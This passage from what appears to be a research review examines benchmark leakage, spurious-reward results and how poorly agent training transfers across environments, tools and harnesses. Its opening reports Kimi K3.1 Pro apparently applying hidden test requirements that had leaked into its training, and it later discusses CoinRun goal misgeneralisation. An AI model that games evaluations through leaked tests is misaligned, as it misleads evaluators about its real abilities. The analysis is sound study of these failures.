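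| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the task normally | 9 of 63 (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| Listing its instructions | 34 of 66 (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

If the two models were equally prone to this, a split as uneven as 9 to 1 would occur less than 2% of the time. The difference in the other setting is far larger.

One task requires a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale but gives no vocal ranges. When K3.1 Pro listed its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. In a task about the beta activity of food, it considered an extra correction to its calculation but rejected it because of a prohibition that it wrongly attributed to its instructions. It then submitted a value that the hidden test accepts.

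Some of these matches could be good guesses, since music textbooks give standard ranges for soprano, alto, tenor and bass. K3's match rate gives a rough estimate of how often guesses and errors by the judge produce a match. It was 9.1%, well below K3.1 Pro's 51.5%. K3 may not be a clean baseline, since LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that it was also unusually preoccupied with being evaluated. But if K3 had also trained on test material, the comparison would understate the problem in K3.1 Pro.

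How the rules got into K3.1 Pro is unknown. An agent trained on the real tasks could learn to follow a hidden rule from its rewards alone. But K3.1 Pro presents the rules as instructions, which suggests that they appeared in its training text, perhaps in tasks written by someone with access to the hidden tests. This would be leakage even if nobody at Moonshot knew about it.

### Random rewards and Qwen's mathematics scores

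Leakage can also happen in pretraining. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a test in which researchers give a pretrained model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other questions from the same test, and over many runs it produced 96% of the coding benchmark HumanEval, including reference solutions. To estimate how much such leaks matter, the researchers calculate an Anti-Hack score, which counts every leaked item as wrong but keeps it in the total. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2 to 68.6, which takes it from first to last among four models, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base falls only from 78.0 to 76.5. The Anti-Hack score understates a model's ability if the model could have solved some leaked items anyway, and overstates it if the test missed leaks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting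 AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants leaderboards to publish a second score of this kind, along with leakage checks and the hidden requirements of their tests.

Test questions that leaked into pretraining data may help to explain a puzzling result from 2025. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding wrong answers raised the score by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct ones raised it by 29.1. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers often failed to improve models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

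Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues pointed to Qwen's tendency to write code in its reasoning without running it. The model was more accurate when it did this, and training raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%.

Shao and colleagues traced the effect of random rewards to GRPO's cap on large changes in a word's probability. Suppose the cap stops rewarding any increase of more than 20%. A word with a probability of 0.1 reaches the cap at 0.12, but a word at 0.9 can never reach it, because 0.9 × 1.2 is more than 1. The cap therefore limits unlikely words more than likely ones, so random rewards can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. When the researchers removed the cap's effect, the reliable gains from random rewards disappeared.

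Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) that contamination was the explanation. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. It completed none from a set of problems released after the model. They then repeated the reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have leaked. Correct rewards steadily improved the model on these problems, but random or wrong rewards did not.

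These explanations are compatible. The cap explains how training on uninformative rewards can push a model towards its existing habits, and contamination explains why those habits would include correct answers to MATH-500. A later paper, *Exploration v.s. Exploitation* (December 2025), agrees that the cap makes a model more confident in its usual outputs, but argues that random rewards can also help without contamination.

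The dispute weakens one part of the case for the oracle performance gap. Chen and colleagues' main experiments used Qwen2.5 models, and two of their four benchmarks were MATH and GSM8K. They argued that leakage in pretraining could not explain the tiny gaps, because both trained copies beat the untrained model. But random rewards also lifted Qwen well above its starting score, so such an improvement does not rule out leakage. If the model had seen both the training and the test questions during pretraining, it would matter little which set it was later trained on. Their results with Llama-3-8B and on tasks other than mathematics are better evidence that the gaps are small for other reasons too.

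## What carries over from one training environment to another

Sutskever's argument depends on models generalising poorly from the environments they train in. Researchers measured this kind of generalisation in video games years before reinforcement learning became a standard way to train language-model agents.

### The agent that ran right

Researchers used to test most game-playing agents on the same levels they had trained on. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game called CoinRun to keep training and test levels separate. The character starts at the left of each level, avoids obstacles and earns a reward only by reaching a coin at the far right. Because a program generates the levels, researchers can train an agent on as many as they like and then test it on new ones. The table shows the percentage of levels that two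 neural networks solved.

| Training levels | Smaller network, training levels | Smaller network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. The larger network needed about 4,000 training levels to bring the gap below two percentage points, and the smaller one needed 16,000.

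Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to Procgen, a collection of 16 games, and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. The researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order. The agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

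Even an agent that solves new CoinRun levels may not have learned to look for coins, because the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) moved the coin to random places after training, and the agent generally ran past it to the end. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right.

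Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward could not have taught the agent to tell the two goals apart. Running right was probably easier to learn. To check whether the agent was heading for the wall behind the coin, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through that wall. It kept running right all 114 times it reached the wall.

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them for the wrong goal. The agent that ran right after the coin was moved is an example, since it still dodged monsters and finished the level. An agent that dies on an unfamiliar obstacle has a different problem, which is that it lacks an ability. Training on more levels of the usual kind helps only with a lack of ability. The agent that collected 59.1% of the moved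 coins had trained on 100,000 levels, all with the coin on the right.

Correcting the agent's goal took surprisingly little variation in the coin's position. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

Kimi K3.1 Pro may be an example of the same failure in a language model. When it kept applying hidden test rules that the edited tasks contradicted, it was still working towards requirements, but the wrong ones. A low score in a new environment is not enough on its own to tell this failure from a lack of ability.

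### Training in one of five environments

Language models start with far more general knowledge than game-playing networks, so they might transfer better. Xi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in five text environments. Besides WebShop and BabyAI, they used SearchQA, where the agent answers questions using a search engine; TextCraft, where it crafts Minecraft items; and ALFWorld, where it does chores in a simulated household.

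Within one environment, the models generalised well. Xi and colleagues classed tasks as easy or hard by how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved them. Training that model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%, nearly as much as training on hard tasks did (81.4%). It probably learned how the shop works, which helps with both kinds of task. The gain was smaller in SearchQA, where training on easy questions raised the score on hard ones from 10.4% to 21.1%, compared with 27.0% after training on hard questions.

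The agents also needed fewer turns after training. Once trained on easy BabyAI tasks, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 4.2 turns per task in that environment, down from 10.8.

Far less carried over to other environments. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's scores in percent, with scores in the training environment in bold.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
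|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

Training in WebShop raised the WebShop score by 57.9 points and scores in the other four environments by an average of 4.8. Across all five training environments, the average gain was 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 points elsewhere. For the smaller model, these averages were 50.7 and 3.3.

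Fifteen of the 20 scores in unfamiliar environments rose, so training usually transfers to some extent. But about three fifths of the total gain came from BabyAI, where every kind of training helped. On average, SearchQA and ALFWorld scores hardly changed or fell slightly. Xi and colleagues suggest that mistakes are hard to recover from in those two environments. For example, ALFWorld responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens", which gives the agent no hint about what to do instead.

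Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, the largest gain from transfer, plausibly because both environments require searching. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar and got many irrelevant products, while the model trained in SearchQA searched for the key details and chose the right item.

The fall in the WebShop score after training in BabyAI is harder to explain. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list. If so, the model lacked an ability it needed in WebShop, rather than pursuing the wrong goal. But this does not explain why the same training raised the smaller, 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 15.3% to 28.4%.

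The fall does not seem to be a chance result of one training run. Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in BabyAI after training it in SearchQA, TextCraft or ALFWorld, and its WebShop score fell by 2.7, 15.3 and 8.6 points respectively.

An automatic classification of failed attempts also suggests that the models often lacked ability in unfamiliar environments. In WebShop, agents contradicted themselves or forgot earlier results in 4.3% of failed attempts if they had trained there, compared with 21.9% if they had trained elsewhere.

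### Training in several environments

Training in a second environment lowered the model's score in the first only slightly, by an average of 2.0 points over the 20 possible pairs. A model trained in WebShop scored 86.5% there, and still scored 86.3% after training in TextCraft. TextCraft skills lasted less well, and training in SearchQA afterwards cut the TextCraft score from 80.9% to 71.6%.

In Xi and colleagues' experiments, training in one environment did not usually help the model learn the next, though it did little harm. They write that the model's score in the second environment matched or exceeded that of a model trained there alone, but in their detailed results it was higher in only five of the 20 pairs and averaged 2.3 points lower.

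Training order also affected scores in environments the model had not trained in. A model trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher on TextCraft and 10.0 points higher on ALFWorld than one trained in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues attribute this to starting with the easier environment.

They then trained models in all five environments, either one after another or on a random mixture of tasks. The two methods gave similar results, although some ALFWorld and SearchQA skills faded during the longer sequences. Either way, one model could do fairly well in all five. This experiment left no unfamiliar environment to test on, so it does not show whether a broader mixture improves transfer.

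### Which training environments did the least damage

Liu and colleagues found losses where Xi and colleagues mostly found small gains. Liu's group used Llama-3.1-8B in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck), and SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory).

The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its scores there could hardly fall. Liu and colleagues therefore gave one starting model a short round of reinforcement learning in WebShop and trained another on example attempts from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. The table shows how the second model scored when they trained it further in one environment at a time. Each score is a percentage averaged over several checkpoints and three repetitions.

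| Further training in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 | |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 | −6.7 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 | −4.7 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 | −3.7 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** | −2.2 |

All 12 scores outside the training environment fell. The starting model may partly explain the contrast with Xi and colleagues' results, because it had already been trained on examples from three of the four environments, and further training could undo what it had learned. This can't be the whole explanation, since scores also fell in Sokoban, which the examples had not included.

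Training in SciWorld or Sokoban did the least damage. Liu and colleagues identified two properties that might explain this. *State information richness* is the amount of information the agent must process at each step, which they measured as the average number of characters in the environment's description of the situation. *Planning complexity* is the difficulty of planning a long sequence of actions, which they measured as the average number of steps in an attempt, counting every failed attempt as 50 steps, the maximum.

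| Environment | Characters per description | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 |

Sokoban and SciWorld score fairly high on both measures, while WebShop needs fewer steps and ALFWorld has shorter descriptions. Realism seemed to matter less. ALFWorld's household chores are much more like SciWorld's laboratory tasks than Sokoban's box-pushing on a grid is, but the model trained in ALFWorld scored 10.0% in SciWorld and the one trained in Sokoban scored 13.0%.

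Four environments are too few to establish that these two properties explain the pattern. Failures also count as 50 steps, so the step count largely measures how often the starting model fails. The environments with the highest step counts are the ones where that model succeeded least often, so difficulty alone could explain the pattern equally well.

A model may also lose more elsewhere when it learns more in its training environment. ALFWorld training produced both the largest gain and the largest losses. Liu and colleagues tested this by doubling the length of Sokoban training, which raised the gain on Sokoban from 35.7 to 68.4 points. The average loss elsewhere grew from 3.7 to 4.7 points, still less than the 6.7 points after ALFWorld training. Both the environment and the amount of training therefore seem to matter.

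### Irrelevant details, reasoning and earlier training

Liu and colleagues also increased the amount of information directly by adding irrelevant details to the descriptions in about half of the training attempts, without changing the task or the reward. For example, an agent that had to slice an apple might also read that the wall was blue.

In the 15 reported comparisons, the score in an unfamiliar environment rose 11 times, fell three times and stayed the same once, with an average change of +2.8 points. The largest change was for a model trained in Sokoban, which scored 24.8% on WebShop with the added details and 15.0% without them. Scores in the training environments changed by no more than 4 points.

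This is better evidence than the comparison of four environments, because only the descriptions changed. It is still unclear why the details helped. The model may have learned to pick out what matters in a longer text, as Liu and colleagues believe, or it may have relied less on the exact wording of its training environment. In most cases the added details reduced the damage from training without preventing it. Even the model with the largest improvement stayed below the 34.4% it had scored on WebShop before its Sokoban training.

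Step-by-step reasoning had a larger effect. Liu and colleagues repeated their experiments with models that gave their actions without writing out reasoning first. After ALFWorld training, the model that had started from supervised examples scored 1.0% on WebShop without reasoning and 30.5% with it. After Sokoban training, leaving out the reasoning raised the Sokoban score from 49.8% to 74.8%, so a developer comparing only those scores would have chosen the model without reasoning. But scores in the other three environments fell from 20.0% to 9.2%, from 34.0% to 25.8%, and from 13.0% to 7.8%.

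In one exception, the other starting model scored higher on Sokoban after training in WebShop without reasoning (17.8%) than with it (12.8%). Models trained without reasoning were also tested without it, so the experiment does not separate how reasoning affects what a model learns from how much it helps on a new task.

The supervised examples helped preserve performance on WebShop but left performance on Sokoban, which was not among the examples, more vulnerable. After Sokoban training, the WebShop score fell from 34.4% to 15.0% in the model without the examples, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% in the model with them. After WebShop training, the Sokoban score barely changed in the model without the examples, going from 12.5% to 12.8%, but fell from 14.1% to 9.0% in the model with them.

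### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

These losses seem to conflict with the widely repeated claim in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) that reinforcement learning (RL) generalises while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers only memorises.

Chu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, then tested it with changed rules. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions such as "north", then had to use "left" and "right" instead. The table shows its accuracy under the changed rules when given text descriptions, with the same amount of computation for both methods.

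| Task | Before this training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Navigation, per step | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

Reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning in both tasks, including when Chu and colleagues changed the colour of the cards or the city. Most of the difference came from the supervised model getting worse. On the navigation task, its score fell by 79.5 points, while the reinforcement-learning model's rose by 11.0. A model trained only to imitate compass directions may keep giving them even when the instructions call for something else.

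Reinforcement learning also depended on some prior supervised training. When Chu and colleagues skipped that step in the card game, every run failed to improve because the model's rambling answers did not produce useful rewards. After too much supervised training, reinforcement learning could not restore the model's ability to follow a changed rule.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the supervised model's failure to training with one fixed set of instructions. It reports that varying the instructions during training largely solved this problem, and that examples with written reasoning helped models solve harder puzzles. With both changes, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on Sokoban and card arithmetic. Varying the instructions is similar to moving the coin, because the model can no longer rely on a feature that used to be constant.

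Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested a larger change, from mathematics to other subjects. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics problems, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating correct solutions from a larger model.

| Type of test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
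|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Tasks with little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

The 51.0 is the mean of the four scores Huan and colleagues list, although the paper prints 60.0. Gains from both methods transferred to other reasoning tasks. Much of the improvement on those tasks came from one planning test, where reinforcement learning raised the score from 10.7% to 65.4%. The starting model had not been trained to follow instructions, so part of the improvement may have come from learning to answer questions properly.

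The two methods differed most on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions in a conversation. Again, most of the difference came from the supervised model getting worse. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's word choice much less than supervised fine-tuning did. This makes sense because reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives, whereas the supervised model had to imitate another model's style.

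The source and number of examples also matter. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning generalised worse when the model saw one correct answer per question. Fine-tuning worked better when the answers came from a model already trained by reinforcement learning than when they came from the stronger Qwen3-14B. Once the supervised model had as many examples as reinforcement learning had attempts, it generalised about as well, and a suitable mixture of sources sometimes made it better.

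The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting results on whether to use supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, including evidence that it helps mainly when the starting model is weak and can do harm when the model is strong.

### Different meanings of "generalise"

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each study changed between training and testing. The table compares scores before and after reinforcement learning.

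| Study | Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Easy WebShop tasks | Hard WebShop tasks | 17.4 | 77.5 |
| Chu and colleagues | Compass directions | Left and right | 80.8 | 91.8 |
| Huan and colleagues | Mathematics | Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 |
| Xi and colleagues | One of five environments | The other four, on average | 37.4 | 40.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | One of four environments | The other three, on average | 23.1 | 18.7 |

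The models and tests differ, so the sizes of the changes are not directly comparable. Still, models clearly improved on harder tasks, tasks with a changed rule and other reasoning questions, but they improved little or did worse when they had to act in an environment with different tools and descriptions.

"Generalise" can also mean keeping an old ability or gaining a new one. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that many comparisons of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning measure only whether the model keeps the abilities it already had. Reinforcement learning can do better on this measure and still add little outside its training environment. Comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning is more useful for studying overfitting to tests, and evidence from agents shows a large transfer gap in that comparison.

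### Small models and few environments

The language models in these experiments had between 3 billion and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Larger networks generalised better in CoinRun, but in Xi and colleagues' experiments the larger model improved hardly more in unfamiliar environments than the smaller one. That comparison covered only two small sizes of one model family, so it is weak evidence about the leading models.

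Most of the experiments used one training environment at a time, whereas leading developers mix many, in some cases hundreds. A mixture keeps the model practicing its other skills, so it should reduce the kind of forgetting that Liu and colleagues measured. But commercial training can last much longer than their usual 150 steps, and the forgetting in their experiments grew when they trained for longer.

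The number of environments may matter less than what varies between them. A developer could add hundreds of coding environments that always give the agent a complete task description and the same tools. The model would see varied code but have little reason to learn what to do when a requirement is missing or a tool has changed. Similarly, an agent trained on 100,000 CoinRun levels had no reason to look for the coin because it was always at the end of the level.

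## Dependence on tool names, formats and agent software

An agent can fail at a task it has practised when only the form of the commands changes. For example, if an online shop renames its "click" action "press" and changes nothing else, a model that learned to write "click" may keep writing it. This narrow form of the transfer gap is easier to study than transfer between different environments, because researchers can hold the task fixed while they change the interface.

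### The agent that kept clicking

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, built tests of this kind from 16 existing environments. Their method, PIPE, renames the actions without changing the tasks or what the actions do. One version uses synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and the other uses meaningless symbols. The prompt still describes every action, so a model that reads the descriptions has the information it needs.

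One AgentLM model, trained on example attempts from WebShop and other environments, scored 61.2 on WebShop with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. GPT-3.5, which did not have that training, rose from 46.0 to 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with symbols, so the new names did not make the task harder for every model. But GPT-5-mini fell from 36.2 to 1.3 with symbols, which shows that a model can score poorly with new names even without training on the original ones.

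In one transcript, a fine-tuned agent had to find a men's dress shirt, and its prompt listed "find" and "press" as the valid actions. The agent tried to click on an option, received the reply "Invalid Action: click. Use press instead." and then tried to click again.

All of this training was supervised imitation of a stronger model's attempts, not reinforcement learning. Imitation directly teaches a model to write "click". Reinforcement learning could produce the same habit, since "press" receives no reward in an environment that accepts only "click", but Gu and colleagues did not test this.

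Their results for Qwen3-8B are less extreme than the AgentLM collapse. The table shows how much imitation training changed Qwen3-8B's score under each set of names.

| Environment | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +75.7 | +67.1 | +70.1 |
| SciWorld | +26.1 | +11.8 | +8.7 |
| ALFWorld | +5.0 | −10.5 | −14.5 |

When the names changed, the model kept most of its WebShop gain but less than half of its SciWorld gain, and it did worse in ALFWorld than before training. Gu and colleagues suggest that models memorise names when they must learn many actions from few examples, as in SciWorld and ALFWorld. AgentLM's collapse on WebShop fits this explanation less well, because WebShop has only two actions.

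A developer who chooses a checkpoint by its score under the original names can also pick one that has become worse under new names. When Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a different set of examples, its score on database tasks at first rose under the original names and fell under the new ones, though the gap narrowed with further training.

### Reinforcement learning with rewritten tools

*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) directly compared imitation with reinforcement learning. The study focused on tool schemas, which list the names, descriptions and arguments of the tools a model can call. Its software rewrites a schema and translates each call made under the new schema back into the original action, so the task and its possible outcomes stay the same.

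One tool sets a thermostat's zone, mode and temperature in a single call. A rewrite called merging combines it with the other climate tools into one general tool, and the model specifies the operation in an argument. The transaction rewrite replaces the single call with five: one to open a transaction, one for each setting and one to commit. In schema discovery, the model must look up the available operations before using them.

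Liu, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B either on the original tools alone or on a mixture of seven schemas that included these three rewrites. The table gives success rates in percent on 2,748 synthetic requests.

| Tools in the test | Before training | Imitation, original tools | Reinforcement learning, original tools | Imitation, mixture | Reinforcement learning, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
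| Original | 77 | 79 | 82 | 69 | 81 |
| Merged | 36 | 47 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Transaction | 28 | 18 | 30 | 51 | 62 |
| Schema discovery | 7 | 2 | 13 | 74 | 75 |

After reinforcement learning on the original tools, the model scored 52 points lower with transactions than with those tools. The gap was already 49 points before training, and training did not lower the score on any of the 12 schemas tested. Reinforcement learning did not fix the model's existing weaknesses, whereas similarly narrow imitation training made some of them worse.

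Reinforcement learning can still hurt performance when the training is narrow enough. Training only on transactions lowered the score from 77% to 63% on another rewrite, in which the agent must first exchange a value for a reference code.

The training settings also affected the results. With an earlier version of the mixture, the model reached 75% on schema discovery without a KL penalty but only 25% with a small one, presumably because the penalty kept it too close to its earlier behaviour. In runs trained only on transactions, the score on schema discovery reached 49% when the environment rejected invalid calls, but only about 9% when it carried out the action each call was evidently meant to perform.

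To see whether the gains depended on the subject matter, Liu, Tan and colleagues trained on eight domains, such as laundry and car navigation, and tested on four others, such as calendars and robot vacuums. Reinforcement learning kept 65% of its gain on transactions and 71% on schema discovery, compared with 43% and 67% for imitation. Reinforcement learning's advantage on schema discovery is small, and its advantage on transactions is uncertain because the share that imitation kept ranged from 8% to 61% across four runs.

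Gains carried over only to new schemas that resembled those used in training. In a separate imitation experiment, scores rose by 14.6 points on the rewrites used in training, 11.2 on a stronger version of one of them and 8.8 on new combinations. On new kinds of rewrite, the score fell by 2.4 points or rose by 1.2. The researchers did not run a matching experiment for reinforcement learning, but they tested their reinforcement-learning model on four existing benchmarks with rewritten tools. The model gained an average of 3.0 points with the rewrites used in its training and 0.3 with the others.

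Whether imitation or reinforcement learning worked better depended on the test. Liu, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in a generated airline customer-service environment. On new tasks from that environment, imitation alone beat reinforcement learning alone by 39.6 points. On the airline tasks of an existing benchmark, τ²-bench, reinforcement learning alone beat imitation alone by 9.7 points, and imitation followed by reinforcement learning beat imitation alone by 10.8 points.

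The order may have reversed because imitation quickly taught the conventions of the generated environment, which would help only on a test that shares them. The experiment does not establish the cause, and the exact differences are uncertain because the benchmark has only 50 airline tasks. Still, a developer who used results on the generated tasks to choose the training order would have picked the one that did worse on the benchmark.

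### Training for the same choice under different interfaces

Standard training scores each attempt separately, so showing a model many interfaces does not by itself teach it to treat equivalent ones alike. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) add a requirement that it do so, using Cross-Interface Policy Regularization.

The method starts by removing informative names. A weather tool written as forecast(city, date) becomes function_01(arg_01, arg_02), but its description stays the same. A program then copies the interface, renumbers and reorders the tools, and adds a worse version of each, such as a deprecated or slower one. Because the program made the copy, it can identify which tools match.

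The model works on the same request under both interfaces, and training penalises differences between its choices:

loss = task loss + λ₁ · KL(same response) + λ₂ · KL(new responses)

The "same response" term changes the tool names in one response and compares the model's probabilities at each tool choice before and after the change. The "new responses" term compares the model's average choices across fresh responses generated under each interface, since a new set of options may call for different reasoning. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty.

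As an invented example, suppose the model chooses the right tool with probability 0.9 under the plain interface and 0.6 under the altered one, and otherwise chooses a second tool that both interfaces offer. The penalty is

0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.1) = 0.31

The penalty would be zero if the model's probabilities matched under both interfaces. A model that made the same wrong choice under both would also incur no penalty, so the task loss is still needed to teach the right choice. In deployment, an adapter gives the model numbered tool names and translates its calls back to the real names.

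Tajdini and colleagues tested two models on 2,501 function-calling questions, with interface changes they had kept out of training. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two rows use numbered names.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B, original | Qwen2.5-3B, unseen changes | Qwen3.5-4B, original | Qwen3.5-4B, unseen changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 33.9 | 84.2 | 73.9 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 73.3 | 40.6 | 84.8 | 76.4 |
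| Reinforcement learning with altered interfaces | 74.0 | 54.2 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| The same, with consistency penalties | 74.9 | 56.1 | 85.0 | 80.7 |

Standard reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's accuracy by 9.6 points on the original interfaces and 6.7 on the altered ones, so most of the gain transferred. The full method added another 15.5 points under the unseen changes, of which numbered names contributed 8.9, practice with altered interfaces 4.7, and the consistency penalties only 1.9. Each configuration had only one training run, so the evidence that the penalties help is weak.

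Most of the changes not seen in training added a cheaper or faster tool under a new name, so the familiar name belonged to the worse option. In half of these tests the user expressed no preference, so choosing the familiar tool was not clearly a mistake. Some training tasks had paired a tool with a slower version of it, so the speed tests were not entirely new.

On τ²-bench, where agents complete longer tasks with a simulated user, the Qwen3.5-4B model trained with consistency penalties had the smallest drop in score when the interface changed. However, the model trained with standard reinforcement learning scored higher on both the original and the altered interfaces.

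The method did restore most of an AgentLM model's performance, this time through supervised training. Renaming "search" and "click" to "find" and "press" had cut the model's WebShop reward from 78.9 to 5.5. After consistency training, it scored 76.0 with the synonyms. But the original model already scored 75.7 when the adapter gave it numbered names, so the adapter alone would have prevented most of its loss.

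### Scores from a developer's own agent software

Replacing an agent's software can change more than tool names, including how much of its earlier work the model sees and when it has to stop. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes models that come to depend on the order in which their training software presents past steps, or on its cues for reflecting and stopping. To address this, the developers of KAT-Coder-V2.5, a coding model, train it in varied agent software.

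Some dependence on agent software may be harmless if the model is used in the software it was trained in. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning for the Laguna coding models runs in the same agent software that customers use, so those customers benefit from the training even if it does not transfer to other software. A score measured in that software is less informative for someone who plans to run the model in another.

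A model's score can depend heavily on the agent software it runs in. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standardised program and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software. A reader who compared the 55.4% with the score of another company's model in the standardised program would credit Claude with an advantage that may come from the software.

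Claude Code might be better software for any model, so these two scores do not show that Opus 4.5 overfitted to it. To measure dependence caused by training, a developer would have to test the model before and after training in both programs. If the score rose by 10 points in the developer's own software and 3 points in the other program, 7 points of the gain would depend on the software.

In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B in four coding programs, using two versions of reinforcement learning, and also tested it in a fifth, unfamiliar program. The average success rate rose by 0.5 and 0.8 percentage points in the four training programs and changed by −0.03 and +0.13 points in the fifth. The gains were too small to show whether anything transferred. The choice of program mattered far more than the training, with average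 success ranging from 2.1% in Aider to 9.3% in OpenHands. Because the model learned from stored attempts and solved so few tasks, the result may not apply to stronger agents.

In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report larger gains for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on SWE-bench Verified. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 64.0% to 70.4% in OpenHands, from 62.4% to 68.2% in Claude Code and from 57.2% to 66.6% in OpenCode. They trained in these same programs, so the results do not show whether the score would also improve in a new one.

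Models do not always score higher in their developer's own agent software. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, compared the length of task that models could complete in those two products and in METR's general-purpose agent software. Opus 4.5 did about as well in a simple loop as in Claude Code, and GPT-5 did no better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's software. Codex and Claude Code usually have a person checking the work. METR's tests have no user, but GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering one further help. METR adds that GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for Codex, might do better there.

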